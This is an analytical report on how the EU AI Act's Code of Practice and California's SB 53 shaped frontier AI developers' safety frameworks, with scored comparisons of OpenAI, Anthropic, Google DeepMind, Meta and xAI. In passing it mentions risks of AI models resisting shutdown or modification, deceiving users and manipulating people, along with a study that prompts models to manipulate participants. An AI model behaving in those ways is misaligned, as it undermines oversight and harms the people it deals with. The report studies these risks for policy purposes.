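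Both companies have therefore given an EU term a Californian definition. The EU's concept of systemic risk covers risks to fundamental rights as well as mass death and property damage. The word "including" leaves both companies' definitions open to other risks, but the numbers they give for what counts as severe are California's. When a document is written for two laws, California's law can influence how a company applies the EU's rules, as well as the reverse.

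The two definitions also differ from SB 53 in the same way. The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, but neither company mentions injuries in the passages that contain the threshold. OpenAI may have borrowed from Anthropic's earlier document, or each company may have shortened the law's definition in the same way independently.

### What is shared, and what is missing

Both laws call for security and incident response, so those clauses are weaker evidence of EU influence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the Code requires adequate cybersecurity for models and the physical infrastructure they run on. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft. OpenAI lists encryption, access limits, staff screening and outside security audits, which any company with valuable software would want anyway.

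The headings in that part of OpenAI's document are nevertheless almost the same as those in the Code's appendix on security, and in the same order. They cover the protection of unreleased weights, "hardening interface-access" to unreleased model parameters, insider threats and security assurance. OpenAI evidently organised its account of its security around the Code, but this does not show that it added any new security measures.

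OpenAI promises to report incidents to the authorities "within the required deadlines" but gives no number of days. This wording satisfies both laws and any later one, including New York's. It also removes one of the best ways to tell the two laws' effects apart, which is to look for the Code's distinctive deadlines for particular kinds of harm.

SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year (Regulatory Oversight, *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements*, 2025), and the Code sets the same interval, so the yearly assessment would remain if either law disappeared. OpenAI counts its 12 months from the effective dates of both.

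OpenAI's summary of its framework omits one of the Code's distinctive requirements and weakens another. It has no forecast of when OpenAI's models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached. It also says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code makes outside evaluation the default. These gaps would count heavily against EU influence in a complete framework, but the forecast's absence from a summary is weak evidence because the version for the AI Office could include it.

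### Which clauses changed what OpenAI does

A clause can come from EU law without changing how anyone at OpenAI works. OpenAI describes the new document largely as a restatement of its Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, the company calls the framework "the foundation" of its approach and says the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal obligations.

The risk tiers support this description. OpenAI's upper two tiers for cyber offence, and for biological and chemical weapons, repeat the "high" and "critical" thresholds of its April 2025 Preparedness Framework almost word for word. For example, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI already used that test for "high" before the EU duties began and SB 53 became law.

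The Californian threshold seems to have changed OpenAI's definition of severe harm but not its tests. OpenAI lowered the definition from thousands of deaths to 50, and from hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to 1 billion. If the company chose its tests according to the size of the harm, it should now look for weaker capabilities than before, because a less capable model can help to kill 50 people. Yet the upper tiers stayed the same.

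The six-monthly decision on Model Reports is more likely to be new conduct. OpenAI had long published system cards, its reports on individual models, when it launched a major model. But a scheduled review requires someone to check, even when no launch is planned, whether people now use a model already on sale in riskier ways or whether new tools have made it more capable.

The exemptions limit the work this creates. OpenAI does not have to update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Suppose OpenAI launches its best model in January and plans to replace it in early August. In July it can skip the update, and the replacement will get its own report. A company that releases new models this often may review its reports on schedule but rarely have to update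 them.

The role of OpenAI Ireland's board is also probably new. OpenAI Ireland is the company's legal provider of models in the EU, and its directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" there. They and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receive material changes to the framework. This fits the Code's requirement, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, that signatories assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Without EU law, the directors would have had little reason to take on this duty. OpenAI does not say whether they can stop a launch in Europe, so their oversight could be anything from a real check to a formality.

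OpenAI limits several of these European procedures to Europe. Updates that follow a change in a model's risks apply to models "subject to the EU AI Act", the Irish board acts "for EU purposes", and the correction plan is for failures to follow the Code. Many American websites limited GDPR rights in the same way. But OpenAI uses one set of risk definitions for all the models the document covers, probably because assessing the same model against two lists would make little sense.

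The result is at most a partial Brussels effect, because OpenAI uses the EU's terms everywhere but follows some of the EU's procedures only in the EU. This difference may matter little in practice. The company sells much the same models in the EU and the US, and if it found a flaw during a European review, it would normally fix it for everyone.

### OpenAI's own account of what it changed

On 31 July 2026, two days before EU enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company had "strengthened" its approach "in line with the EU framework". This is a direct claim that OpenAI changed its conduct, so the post is a natural place to look for examples of such changes.

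Most of the safety examples are older than the EU duties. OpenAI writes that "for years" it has tested models before release, published system cards and brought in outside experts through its Red Teaming Network, whose members try to make models misbehave. It also mentions its Preparedness Framework and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. All of these except the general statement about testing also appear in OpenAI's July 2025 update, where the company said that signing the Code "reinforces" measures it had pioneered over several years.

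OpenAI gave nearly the same list when it decided to sign the Code and a year after the duties began. The main addition to the safety list is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI says "explains" how its practices align with the law. The post gives no example of OpenAI delaying a launch, adding a test or strengthening a safeguard because of the Code's safety chapter.

The post contains better evidence of change on a different subject. OpenAI reports that it is extending its labels for AI-generated content from images to audio and is working on other formats, including text. It links this work to its commitments under another EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. This evidence is better because the company names a practice, how it is changing and a related rule. But OpenAI had worked on such labels for years, so the EU may have expanded or sped up an existing plan.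 The example also doesn't concern severe risks, so it doesn't support the claim that the safety chapter changed OpenAI's conduct.

Its cybersecurity example is weaker. In May 2026, OpenAI launched an EU Cyber Action Plan that gives European agencies and critical infrastructure operators access to its most advanced cyber models. The company says this "aligns with" a Commission action plan, but a company can align with a policy by doing what it already wanted to do. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to supply governments.

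The post is one-sided evidence. OpenAI had reason to show the regulator that it took the law seriously and to show customers that it had been careful all along. The long list of old practices serves the second aim. Mentioning an impressive new safeguard that resulted from the Code would have served both. The post mentions none, which makes it less likely that there was one, but only slightly, because companies often keep security measures and the details of their tests secret.

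### Anthropic's legal document and its voluntary policy

In December 2025, Anthropic also wrote that much of its compliance framework was "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The risks it listed that month were cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic did not add harmful manipulation, which appears only in the EU text, until March 2026, so the first version matched California's list better than the Code's.

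The company kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It said the policy would describe what it believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond or differed from the law. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, it used that freedom to loosen the policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. In the previous version, Anthropic promised safeguards to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

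Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. For now, it defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures.** Anthropic will delay until its own measures are at least as good.

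Suppose Anthropic builds such a model before its safeguards are ready, and a competitor with weak safeguards is a month behind. The earlier policy would have required Anthropic to wait. Neither condition in version 3.0 applies, so the company could go ahead.

The revision also requires Anthropic to now publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and to have an outside expert review the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The two ends of that range match SB 53's three-month interval for summaries of internal risk and the Code's six-month interval for Model Reports. The policy does not cite the laws as a reason for the range, and a company could easily choose it without them.

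The laws could explain the loosening, because a developer that must follow its published framework or pay a penalty has a reason to put modest promises in the legal document and ambitious ones elsewhere. Anthropic's policy comes close to describing this arrangement. Under it, the company will use "separate documents" to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy, and a footnote gives SB 53 as an example. OpenAI made the same division in May, after critics had used SB 53 to hold it to the wording of its Preparedness Framework.

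But the change can be explained without the laws. Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its framework under that law, because the law does not require a developer to keep its old terms. The California State Assembly's analysis describes the bill as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency to ensure safety.

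The separation may still have made revision easier. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of the policy after 3.0, and Anthropic dates the latest, version 3.4, to 8 July 2026, which makes five versions in less than five months. If the policy had been the framework that SB 53 requires, Anthropic would have had to publish a justification for each material change, and a careless sentence could have led to a penalty.

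The Code may restrain Anthropic more than its own policy now does. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must decide whether to develop, release or continue using a model based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. In its compliance document, OpenAI promises that if a model's remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model without further safeguards. It makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic signed the Code too, so it was still bound by the Code's rule after changing its voluntary policy. However, the rule doesn't guarantee caution, because companies have much freedom to judge which risks are acceptable.

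In the example of the competitor a month behind, version 3.0 would let Anthropic proceed, but the Code would still require it to conclude that the risks were acceptable before selling the model in the EU. If Anthropic then waited, or kept the model out of Europe, EU law would be the likely reason. This would be far better evidence of EU influence than any clause in a compliance document, because Anthropic would have delayed or given up sales.

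### How Google, Microsoft and Amazon responded

Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the Code, but they do not appear to have published separate compliance documents of this kind. For Google, the Future of Life Institute's index lists only the Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026 version). The index is incomplete, since it omits OpenAI's governance framework, which came out six days before the Institute stopped collecting evidence. It also does not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

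Google seems to have worked the legal language into its existing framework instead. In the April 2026 version, it says it identifies risks by considering its models' "capabilities, propensities, and affordances", meaning what they can do, what they tend to do, and what tools and access they have. The Code lists the same three things for signatories to consider. But these terms are also common in AI safety research, so sharing them is weaker evidence than sharing a phrase such as "similarly safe or safer".

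Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework has the same title as OpenAI's document but is older than both laws' requirements. METR's *Common Elements* already included it in the March 2025 edition, along with Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework. Microsoft's 2026 revision, which made reviews less frequent, is in some ways clearer evidence than a new compliance document, because a reader can compare the same promise before and after the revision.

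## Harmful manipulation as a risk that only the EU text names

Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess, but SB 53 does not list it. According to METR, the New York and Illinois laws cover the same risks as SB 53, so they omit it too. If a developer added this risk to a document after July 2025, we can rule out California's law as the source of the requirement.

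OpenAI and Anthropic had also considered this risk and set it aside. In spring 2025, both published frameworks that made no commitments on persuasion. If a company adds a risk it recently rejected, something must have changed its mind, whereas there are many reasons it might add a risk it had overlooked.

### What the Code means by harmful manipulation

The Code's safety chapter defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. This would include a chatbot that spends weeks talking undecided voters out of voting, or an assistant that slants its briefings to a finance minister. The Code particularly emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

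The Code requires signatories to always analyse the risk of harmful manipulation. Without this requirement, they could argue that the risk does not belong in a frontier safety policy. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a propagandist can fill social media with fake comments using a cheap, old model.

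For each risk, the Code requires a signatory to gather outside information, evaluate the model, work out how the harm could happen, estimate the risk and monitor the model after release. A company that does all this has changed how it assesses and monitors its models, as well as its list of risks.

### OpenAI dropped persuasion, then brought it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy, and the company graded its models on all four. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category in the version of 15 April 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists that version's tracked categories as biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its usage policies and by investigating misuse instead.

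The EU was moving in the opposite direction. The Code's first draft had listed persuasion and manipulation five months earlier, and MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* discusses a provision on large-scale election interference in the second draft. So OpenAI was not adapting its voluntary policy to the drafts, at least on this point.

Thirteen months later, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks in the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. OpenAI's definition includes the Code's phrase "strategic distortion of human behavior" but leaves out the Code's references to beliefs and high-stakes decision-makers. It adds influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI was already investigating these abuses, so it seems to have fitted the EU's term to its existing work.

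OpenAI wrote very little under the new heading. For each of the other three risks, it describes three tiers of capability, with examples, and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and warns that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although the document defines no tier for manipulation.

The immaturity of the science explains only part of this, because OpenAI wrote out its loss-of-control tiers in full even though it also describes most of them as exploratory.

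OpenAI's section on manipulation is almost empty, which is strong evidence that OpenAI added it because of the Code. If OpenAI had decided for its own reasons that manipulation was a severe risk after all, we would expect it to say what level of capability would worry it. A company that needs to cover every item on a regulator's list might well write only a definition and a promise of further research.

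### Google added a capability level in September 2025

Google DeepMind organises its framework around "Critical Capability Levels", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The first edition, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, but not manipulation, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

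Google added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework on 22 September 2025. A model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts, according to AiNews' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains*. Google did much more than OpenAI by giving manipulation the same kind of threshold as its other misuse risks, and it kept that threshold in the April 2026 version.

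The timing fits the EU explanation, since Google made the change seven weeks after the EU duties began and a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Google also used the Code's exact name for the risk, "harmful manipulation", though other names were available. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes the addition as a category for "persuasiveness", and OpenAI's old category was "persuasion".

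The same revision covered models that might stop people from shutting them down or modifying them. The Code also lists that risk, but SB 53 covers models that evade human control, so this part of the revision is weaker evidence of which law mattered.

Google gave other reasons for revising its framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributes the revision to work with experts in industry, academia and government, and to lessons learned. The Future of Life Institute notes that the framework cites "early research" as the basis for its choice of risks but doesn't describe a formal method for choosing them.

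Google DeepMind's researchers had tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception by early 2024, but Google left manipulation out of the first framework it published a few months later. Having the research was therefore not enough for Google to include it. Google may have needed another year of work to define a threshold, and September 2025 may simply have been the next convenient revision in which to add one. Or the Code may have led Google to turn a research topic into a commitment.

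The evidence for EU influence is weaker for Google than for OpenAI. Google had never tracked the risk and then rejected it, had its own research to draw on, and put the new level in its voluntary framework, where it did not have to satisfy a regulator. The shared name and the dates make some EU influence more likely than not, but Google might have made the same change a year later without the Code.

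### Anthropic added manipulation to its legal document only

Anthropic considered covering persuasion in the 14 May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. After consulting experts, it decided the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Manipulation was also missing from the risks that Anthropic listed when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but the March 2026 version included it. In a summary of its practices updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic repeats the December list almost word for word but adds "and harmful manipulation" after loss of control.

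According to the same summary, the thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but still not manipulation. If new research had convinced the company that manipulation was a catastrophic risk, the company would probably have added it to that policy too, since the policy is meant to reflect best practice and not just the law. Adding the risk only to the compliance document suggests a legal reason, and California's list of risks had not changed.

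The delay is harder to explain, because Anthropic agreed to assess manipulation in July 2025, when it said it would sign the Code. It may have written the December document mainly for California, or covered manipulation from the start in a separate document for the AI Office. Either way, the Code is a likely source of the addition, though the March date is weak evidence of when Anthropic began to work on the risk.

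### Signatories that left it out

Not every company that signed the Code quickly added manipulation to its public framework. xAI published a new version of its framework on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the EU duties began. The Future of Life Institute summarises the framework's two main risks as malicious use and loss of control. xAI included a model's tendency to deceive users, which overlaps with manipulation, but did not give manipulation a separate category.

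In METR's December 2025 comparison, only the frameworks of Google and Nvidia covered harmful manipulation. Nvidia is not a signatory of the Code, while Microsoft and Amazon, whose frameworks omitted the risk, had signed all of it. A researcher who compared the public frameworks of signatories and non-signatories that month would have found almost no effect of signing.

Meta refused to sign, and its July 2025 framework focuses on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. The framework covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, irreparable and "net new", meaning impossible without the model. Propaganda long predates AI, so manipulation might fail Meta's test even if the company took it seriously.

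### Other reasons a company might have had

The order of events helps to test the rival explanations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **November 2024** | The Code's first draft lists persuasion and manipulation |
| **April 2025** | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion |
| **May 2025** | Anthropic leaves persuasion out of its commitments |
| **July–August 2025** | The Commission publishes the final Code, and the EU duties begin |
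| **September 2025** | Google adds harmful manipulation; Newsom signs SB 53 without it |
| **December 2025** | Anthropic announces its compliance framework without it |
| **March 2026** | Anthropic's compliance framework includes it |
| **May 2026** | OpenAI's legal document includes it |

Professional consensus is a poor explanation for why three companies added harmful manipulation as a risk within nine months. OpenAI and Anthropic knew of research on AI persuasion when they left the risk out, because researchers had published studies by 2024, including one by Anthropic. Later findings could have changed their minds, but there was still no agreed way to turn such findings into a safety threshold. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, shows how little companies had to copy. It gives sample tiers for the other three risks but leaves the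 one for manipulation blank, and it suggests ten tests and measures for loss of control but only two studies for manipulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI could have copied Google in adding harmful manipulation, since both acted later. But OpenAI's definition follows the Code's wording more closely than Google's, and both companies put the risk in a legal document, whereas Google had put it in a voluntary one. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's way of complying, in which case the Code would still be part of the cause. Imitation explains Google's decision even less well, because OpenAI tracked persuasion for sixteen months without Google following, and Google added manipulation five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

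Public concern about elections does not seem enough to explain why developers added manipulation to their frameworks. Google left it out of its first framework, even though it published that framework in May 2024, shortly before elections to the European Parliament and six months before an American presidential election. The American midterms of November 2026 fit the timing of OpenAI's decision better, and OpenAI mentions election interference in its definition. But the company already had usage rules and investigators for election interference. Concern about the midterms would give it a reason to do more of that work, but little reason to add an unfinished category to a compliance document.

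None of these explanations accounts for OpenAI's reversal as well as the Code does. For Google, its own research remains a serious alternative.

### Whether anyone tests for it

The most detailed public evidence of testing comes from Google. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a method for measuring how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. The researchers record each participant's attitude to a subject, then randomly assign participants to one of three groups: a comparison group without AI, a group whose AI model is explicitly told to manipulate, and a group whose model is steered less directly. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and tell them the purpose of the study.

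Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if people who talked to the model change their views more than people in the comparison group, the model probably caused the difference. The group without explicit instructions also matters, because a model that manipulates people unprompted is a different problem from one that does so when a propagandist asks.

Running a study with human participants is far more than adding a line to a framework, but we can't credit the study to the EU with any confidence. Such studies take a long time to plan, and Google was working on manipulation before the Code existed. Google still calls its manipulation level "exploratory". A research study may help a company build a test for new models without yet affecting which models it releases.

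The evidence suggests that OpenAI has not added new testing for manipulation before release. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with manipulation than evaluating the model beforehand. This is close to its position in April 2025, when it moved persuasion out of its framework and relied on usage policies and investigations. Although the heading has since returned, OpenAI's approach seems much the same.

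OpenAI's argument has some merit. An influence operation depends on networks of fake accounts and on who sees their posts, which a company can't observe by testing a model in isolation. But the Code's definition also covers a model that is unusually persuasive in a long conversation, and developers can test for that before release. OpenAI graded its models for persuasion until 2025. The Code requires both model evaluations and monitoring, so the AI Office could reasonably ask why OpenAI prefers monitoring. The company may have given a fuller answer in the unpublished version of its framework.

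Anthropic says its compliance framework uses a tiered system to evaluate models against the risks it lists, but does not say in its summary what a model would have to do to reach a tier for manipulation. It lists election integrity separately, among the other subjects it studies, so some of its testing relevant to manipulation may have nothing to do with the Code.

The EU's influence is therefore clearest in OpenAI's text, but there is little sign that OpenAI added new testing. Google has the most developed testing, though how much the EU influenced it is less certain. Neither OpenAI's legal document nor Anthropic's summary describes a launch that the company delayed or restricted because a model was too manipulative.

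OpenAI's system cards from before April 2025 are a useful baseline for checking whether practice has changed, because the company was still grading models for persuasion. If it resumed those grades after signing the Code, with a threshold set in advance, that would be good evidence that EU law had led it to restore a test it had abandoned. A later card that mentions only usage policies and monitoring would suggest that OpenAI had changed little beyond its paperwork.

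## Meta and xAI as comparisons

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the Code in full, so their documents cannot show what they would have done without signing. Among their American competitors, Meta refused the whole Code and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. If signing changes how a developer handles severe risks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should have changed in ways that Meta did not.

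xAI is less useful here than it looks. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, but it accepted the same safety commitments as the other three. For safety frameworks, tests and safeguards, xAI is a signatory, which leaves Meta as the only real comparison.

### Why each company signed what it did

Meta announced its refusal to sign the Code on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published it, according to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI announced its choice at the end of that month. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation.

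xAI therefore accepted one chapter and rejected the rest. Meta accepted none of the Code, but it has not refused every EU code. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, reported on 1 August that Meta had accepted a different voluntary EU code, on the transparency of AI-generated content. According to Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*, the decision continues labelling work that Meta began in February 2024.

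If a researcher finds in 2027 that signatories of this second code label more content than other companies, those signatories will include Meta, which started labelling more than two years before it signed. The companies that sign differ from the others before they sign, which statisticians call selection. The safety chapter has the same problem.

### What Meta did after refusing

Meta published version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework on 14 July 2025, four days before it announced its refusal. This version is a useful baseline because it records what Meta promised just before the EU duties began.

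On 7 April 2026, Meta published a fuller document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, it covers loss of control as well as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. To test for loss of control, Meta will first check whether a model has the minimum abilities needed to contribute to a dangerous scenario. If it does, Meta will test it on harder and more realistic tasks. Meta also promises to publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave, and to report how closely the model follows it.

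So Meta still expanded its framework within nine months, even though it had refused to sign. Some of its new commitments seem to come from California's SB 53. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a way for employees to report, anonymously if they wish, any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is SB 53's wording. Meta also says it will assess the catastrophic risks of models it uses internally and, "as appropriate", give the authorities a summary, which resembles another duty in SB 53.

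One of Meta's promises, to update its report on a model if the model is involved in a major incident, is closer to the Code than to SB 53. The Code calls for updates when a model's risks change, whereas SB 53 requires public reports when a model is deployed. A careful company might make this promise without any law, but EU law could also have prompted it, because Meta must comply with Article 55 whether or not it signed the Code.

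Meta's management changed in the same period. Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer in 2025. Before he joined, he had argued that superintelligent systems could help rogue actors engineer biological weapons. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of catastrophic AI risk, left in November. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta has put more emphasis on catastrophic risks since the reshuffle.

This weakens the comparison because it breaks the parallel trends assumption. If new managers made Meta more careful, Meta no longer shows how Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would have behaved without signing, and signing will look less effective than it was.

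### What xAI did after signing the safety chapter

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025, shortly before it signed. In their study of the twelve published frameworks, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI did so without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. On 20 August, xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version that left out specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

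The final version of xAI's framework still has numerical limits for some risks, including chemical and biological weapons. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure for deciding about release when a limit is breached, and no person or body with defined authority to make that decision. The Code requires signatories to link risk tiers to safeguards and to assign responsibility for systemic risk. The Institute listed no later xAI framework by 3 June 2026, though its index has omitted other companies' documents.

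xAI's framework also defines catastrophic misuse as a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over 1 billion dollars in damage. The Code sets no such figures. The phrase and the dollar amount resemble SB 53, which was then still a bill, so even this signatory's text shows little sign of the Code.

xAI may have given the AI Office a stricter framework in private, and the Office had no power to enforce the rules until August 2026. Still, a signature is clearly a poor measure of what a company does. A study that simply compared xAI with Meta would find that the company that signed the safety chapter published weaker commitments while the company that refused expanded its own.

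### The five companies side by side

The grades in the table are from the Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, and the framework dates are as of 3 June 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Code** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Safety chapter only | Refused |
| **Latest voluntary framework listed** | April 2026 | April 2025 | April 2026 | August 2025 | April 2026 |
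| **Separate legal compliance document** | Yes | Yes | None known | None known | None known |
| **Public description of intended model behaviour** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Promised |
| **Grade for risk assessment** | C+ | C+ | C+ | D− | D+ |
| **Grade for safety framework** | B− | C+ | C | D | C− |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are ahead of Meta on both grades, but they were already ahead before anyone signed. xAI is behind Meta on both.

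The effect of signing should be clearest in outside testing, because the Code makes it the default and SB 53 does not require it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised the variety of OpenAI's outside testers, but OpenAI disclosed that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint", and another noted that Google had no formal audit. Meta had conducted more outside evaluations than before, and it pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. The public record therefore shows no clear divide between signatories and Meta in outside testing.

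*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that Meta and three signatories of the Code all weakened their promises to pause. A pressure common to all four, such as competition, explains this better than their different choices about the Code.

### How the frameworks scored

Ratings by outside experts are a more systematic measure. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked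 it.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed the safety chapter** | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, xAI 16%, Cohere 8% | 21% |
| **Did not sign** | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% | 16% |

The signatories lead by about 5 points, but almost certainly not because they signed. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the signatories' average falls to 16%, the same as the other companies' average. Anthropic's framework in the study dates from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025, before either company had signed. The lead reflects selection, since two companies that already had unusually detailed frameworks later chose to sign.

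Meta scored slightly higher than Google because, according to Stelling and colleagues, it made more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google relied more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch, which rated companies on a broader range of evidence, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. How Meta compares with Google therefore depends on whether we rate written promises or wider conduct. xAI had the lowest score of all twelve companies on treating risks, at 5%.

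These are scores from a single round, so they cannot show whether signatories improved faster.

### What the AI Safety Index can show about change

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since 2024, which makes a before-and-after comparison look possible. In the latest edition, seven experts graded companies in six areas. The Institute converts the grades to numbers (a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0) and averages them into an overall score.

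However, the index cannot be used for a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of signing, because it has no two comparable editions, one from before companies decided whether to sign and one from after. The July 2025 edition came out while companies were still deciding, but the Institute has since changed its list of indicators. The Summer 2026 edition took 35 of its 37 indicators from the edition that Cumming (2025) announced on 2 December, but the companies had already decided by then.

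Comparing the last two editions can answer the narrower question of whether the signatories pulled further ahead of Meta after signing, as California's law took effect and EU enforcement approached. The calculation below converts the December letter grades into score ranges. A D, for example, covers 1.0 to just under 1.3.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (average)** | 2.20 to 2.57 | 2.32 | −0.25 to +0.12 |
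| **Meta** | 1.00 to 1.30 | 1.32 | +0.02 to +0.32 |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **−0.57 to +0.10** |

Relative to Meta, the three signatories gained at most 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 points and may have lost as much as 0.25 + 0.32 = 0.57 points.

The result changes with the comparison group. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are Chinese developers that have not signed the Code, and their average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.46 points. If we use them instead of Meta, the estimated effect of signing becomes −0.09 to +0.58 points, so signing appears to have raised scores or had little effect. But these companies work under different laws and face different competitors.

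The index has other weaknesses as a measure of the Code's effect. Signing the Code is itself one of the indicators, so a signatory can gain credit without changing anything else. The panel received a summary of the Code's requirements alongside the evidence, which may have led some members to favour companies that follow the Code's structure. The grades also depend partly on a survey that companies can decline to answer, as xAI did in 2026 for the first time since the first edition.

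Rankings are even less reliable than scores. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In December, xAI and Z.ai ranked immediately above Meta (Fortune, 2025), and all three had a D. The scores of xAI and Z.ai then both fell below 0.9, so Meta would have taken fourth place even if its own score had not changed.

xAI's decline is harder to dismiss. It fell from a D to 0.65, a loss of at least 0.35 points. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to the area called Current Harms, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. To explain the whole decline, xAI's score in that area would have had to fall by at least 2.1 points, so it probably lost ground elsewhere too. Mistral, which signed the Code in full, came last with 0.33.

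### Signing the Code and being subject to EU law

Even if the ratings were perfect, Meta would be a poor stand-in for a developer unaffected by EU law. Article 55 binds Meta too, and UGGC Avocats report that the Commission said it would check non-signatories more strictly. Meta may have written a more detailed framework in 2026 partly because it expected those checks. If so, comparing signatories with Meta understates the effect of EU law.

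California's SB 53 probably covers all five companies. This helps the comparison because the law should push signatories and Meta in the same direction. But the Code can add little where it overlaps with SB 53. Much of what signing requires, such as sending Model Reports to the AI Office, happens in private, so the public ratings cannot detect it.

The small number of companies also limits what the comparison can show. In a comparison of four signatories of the safety chapter with Meta, which refused to sign, Meta would have the most extreme result by chance one time in five.

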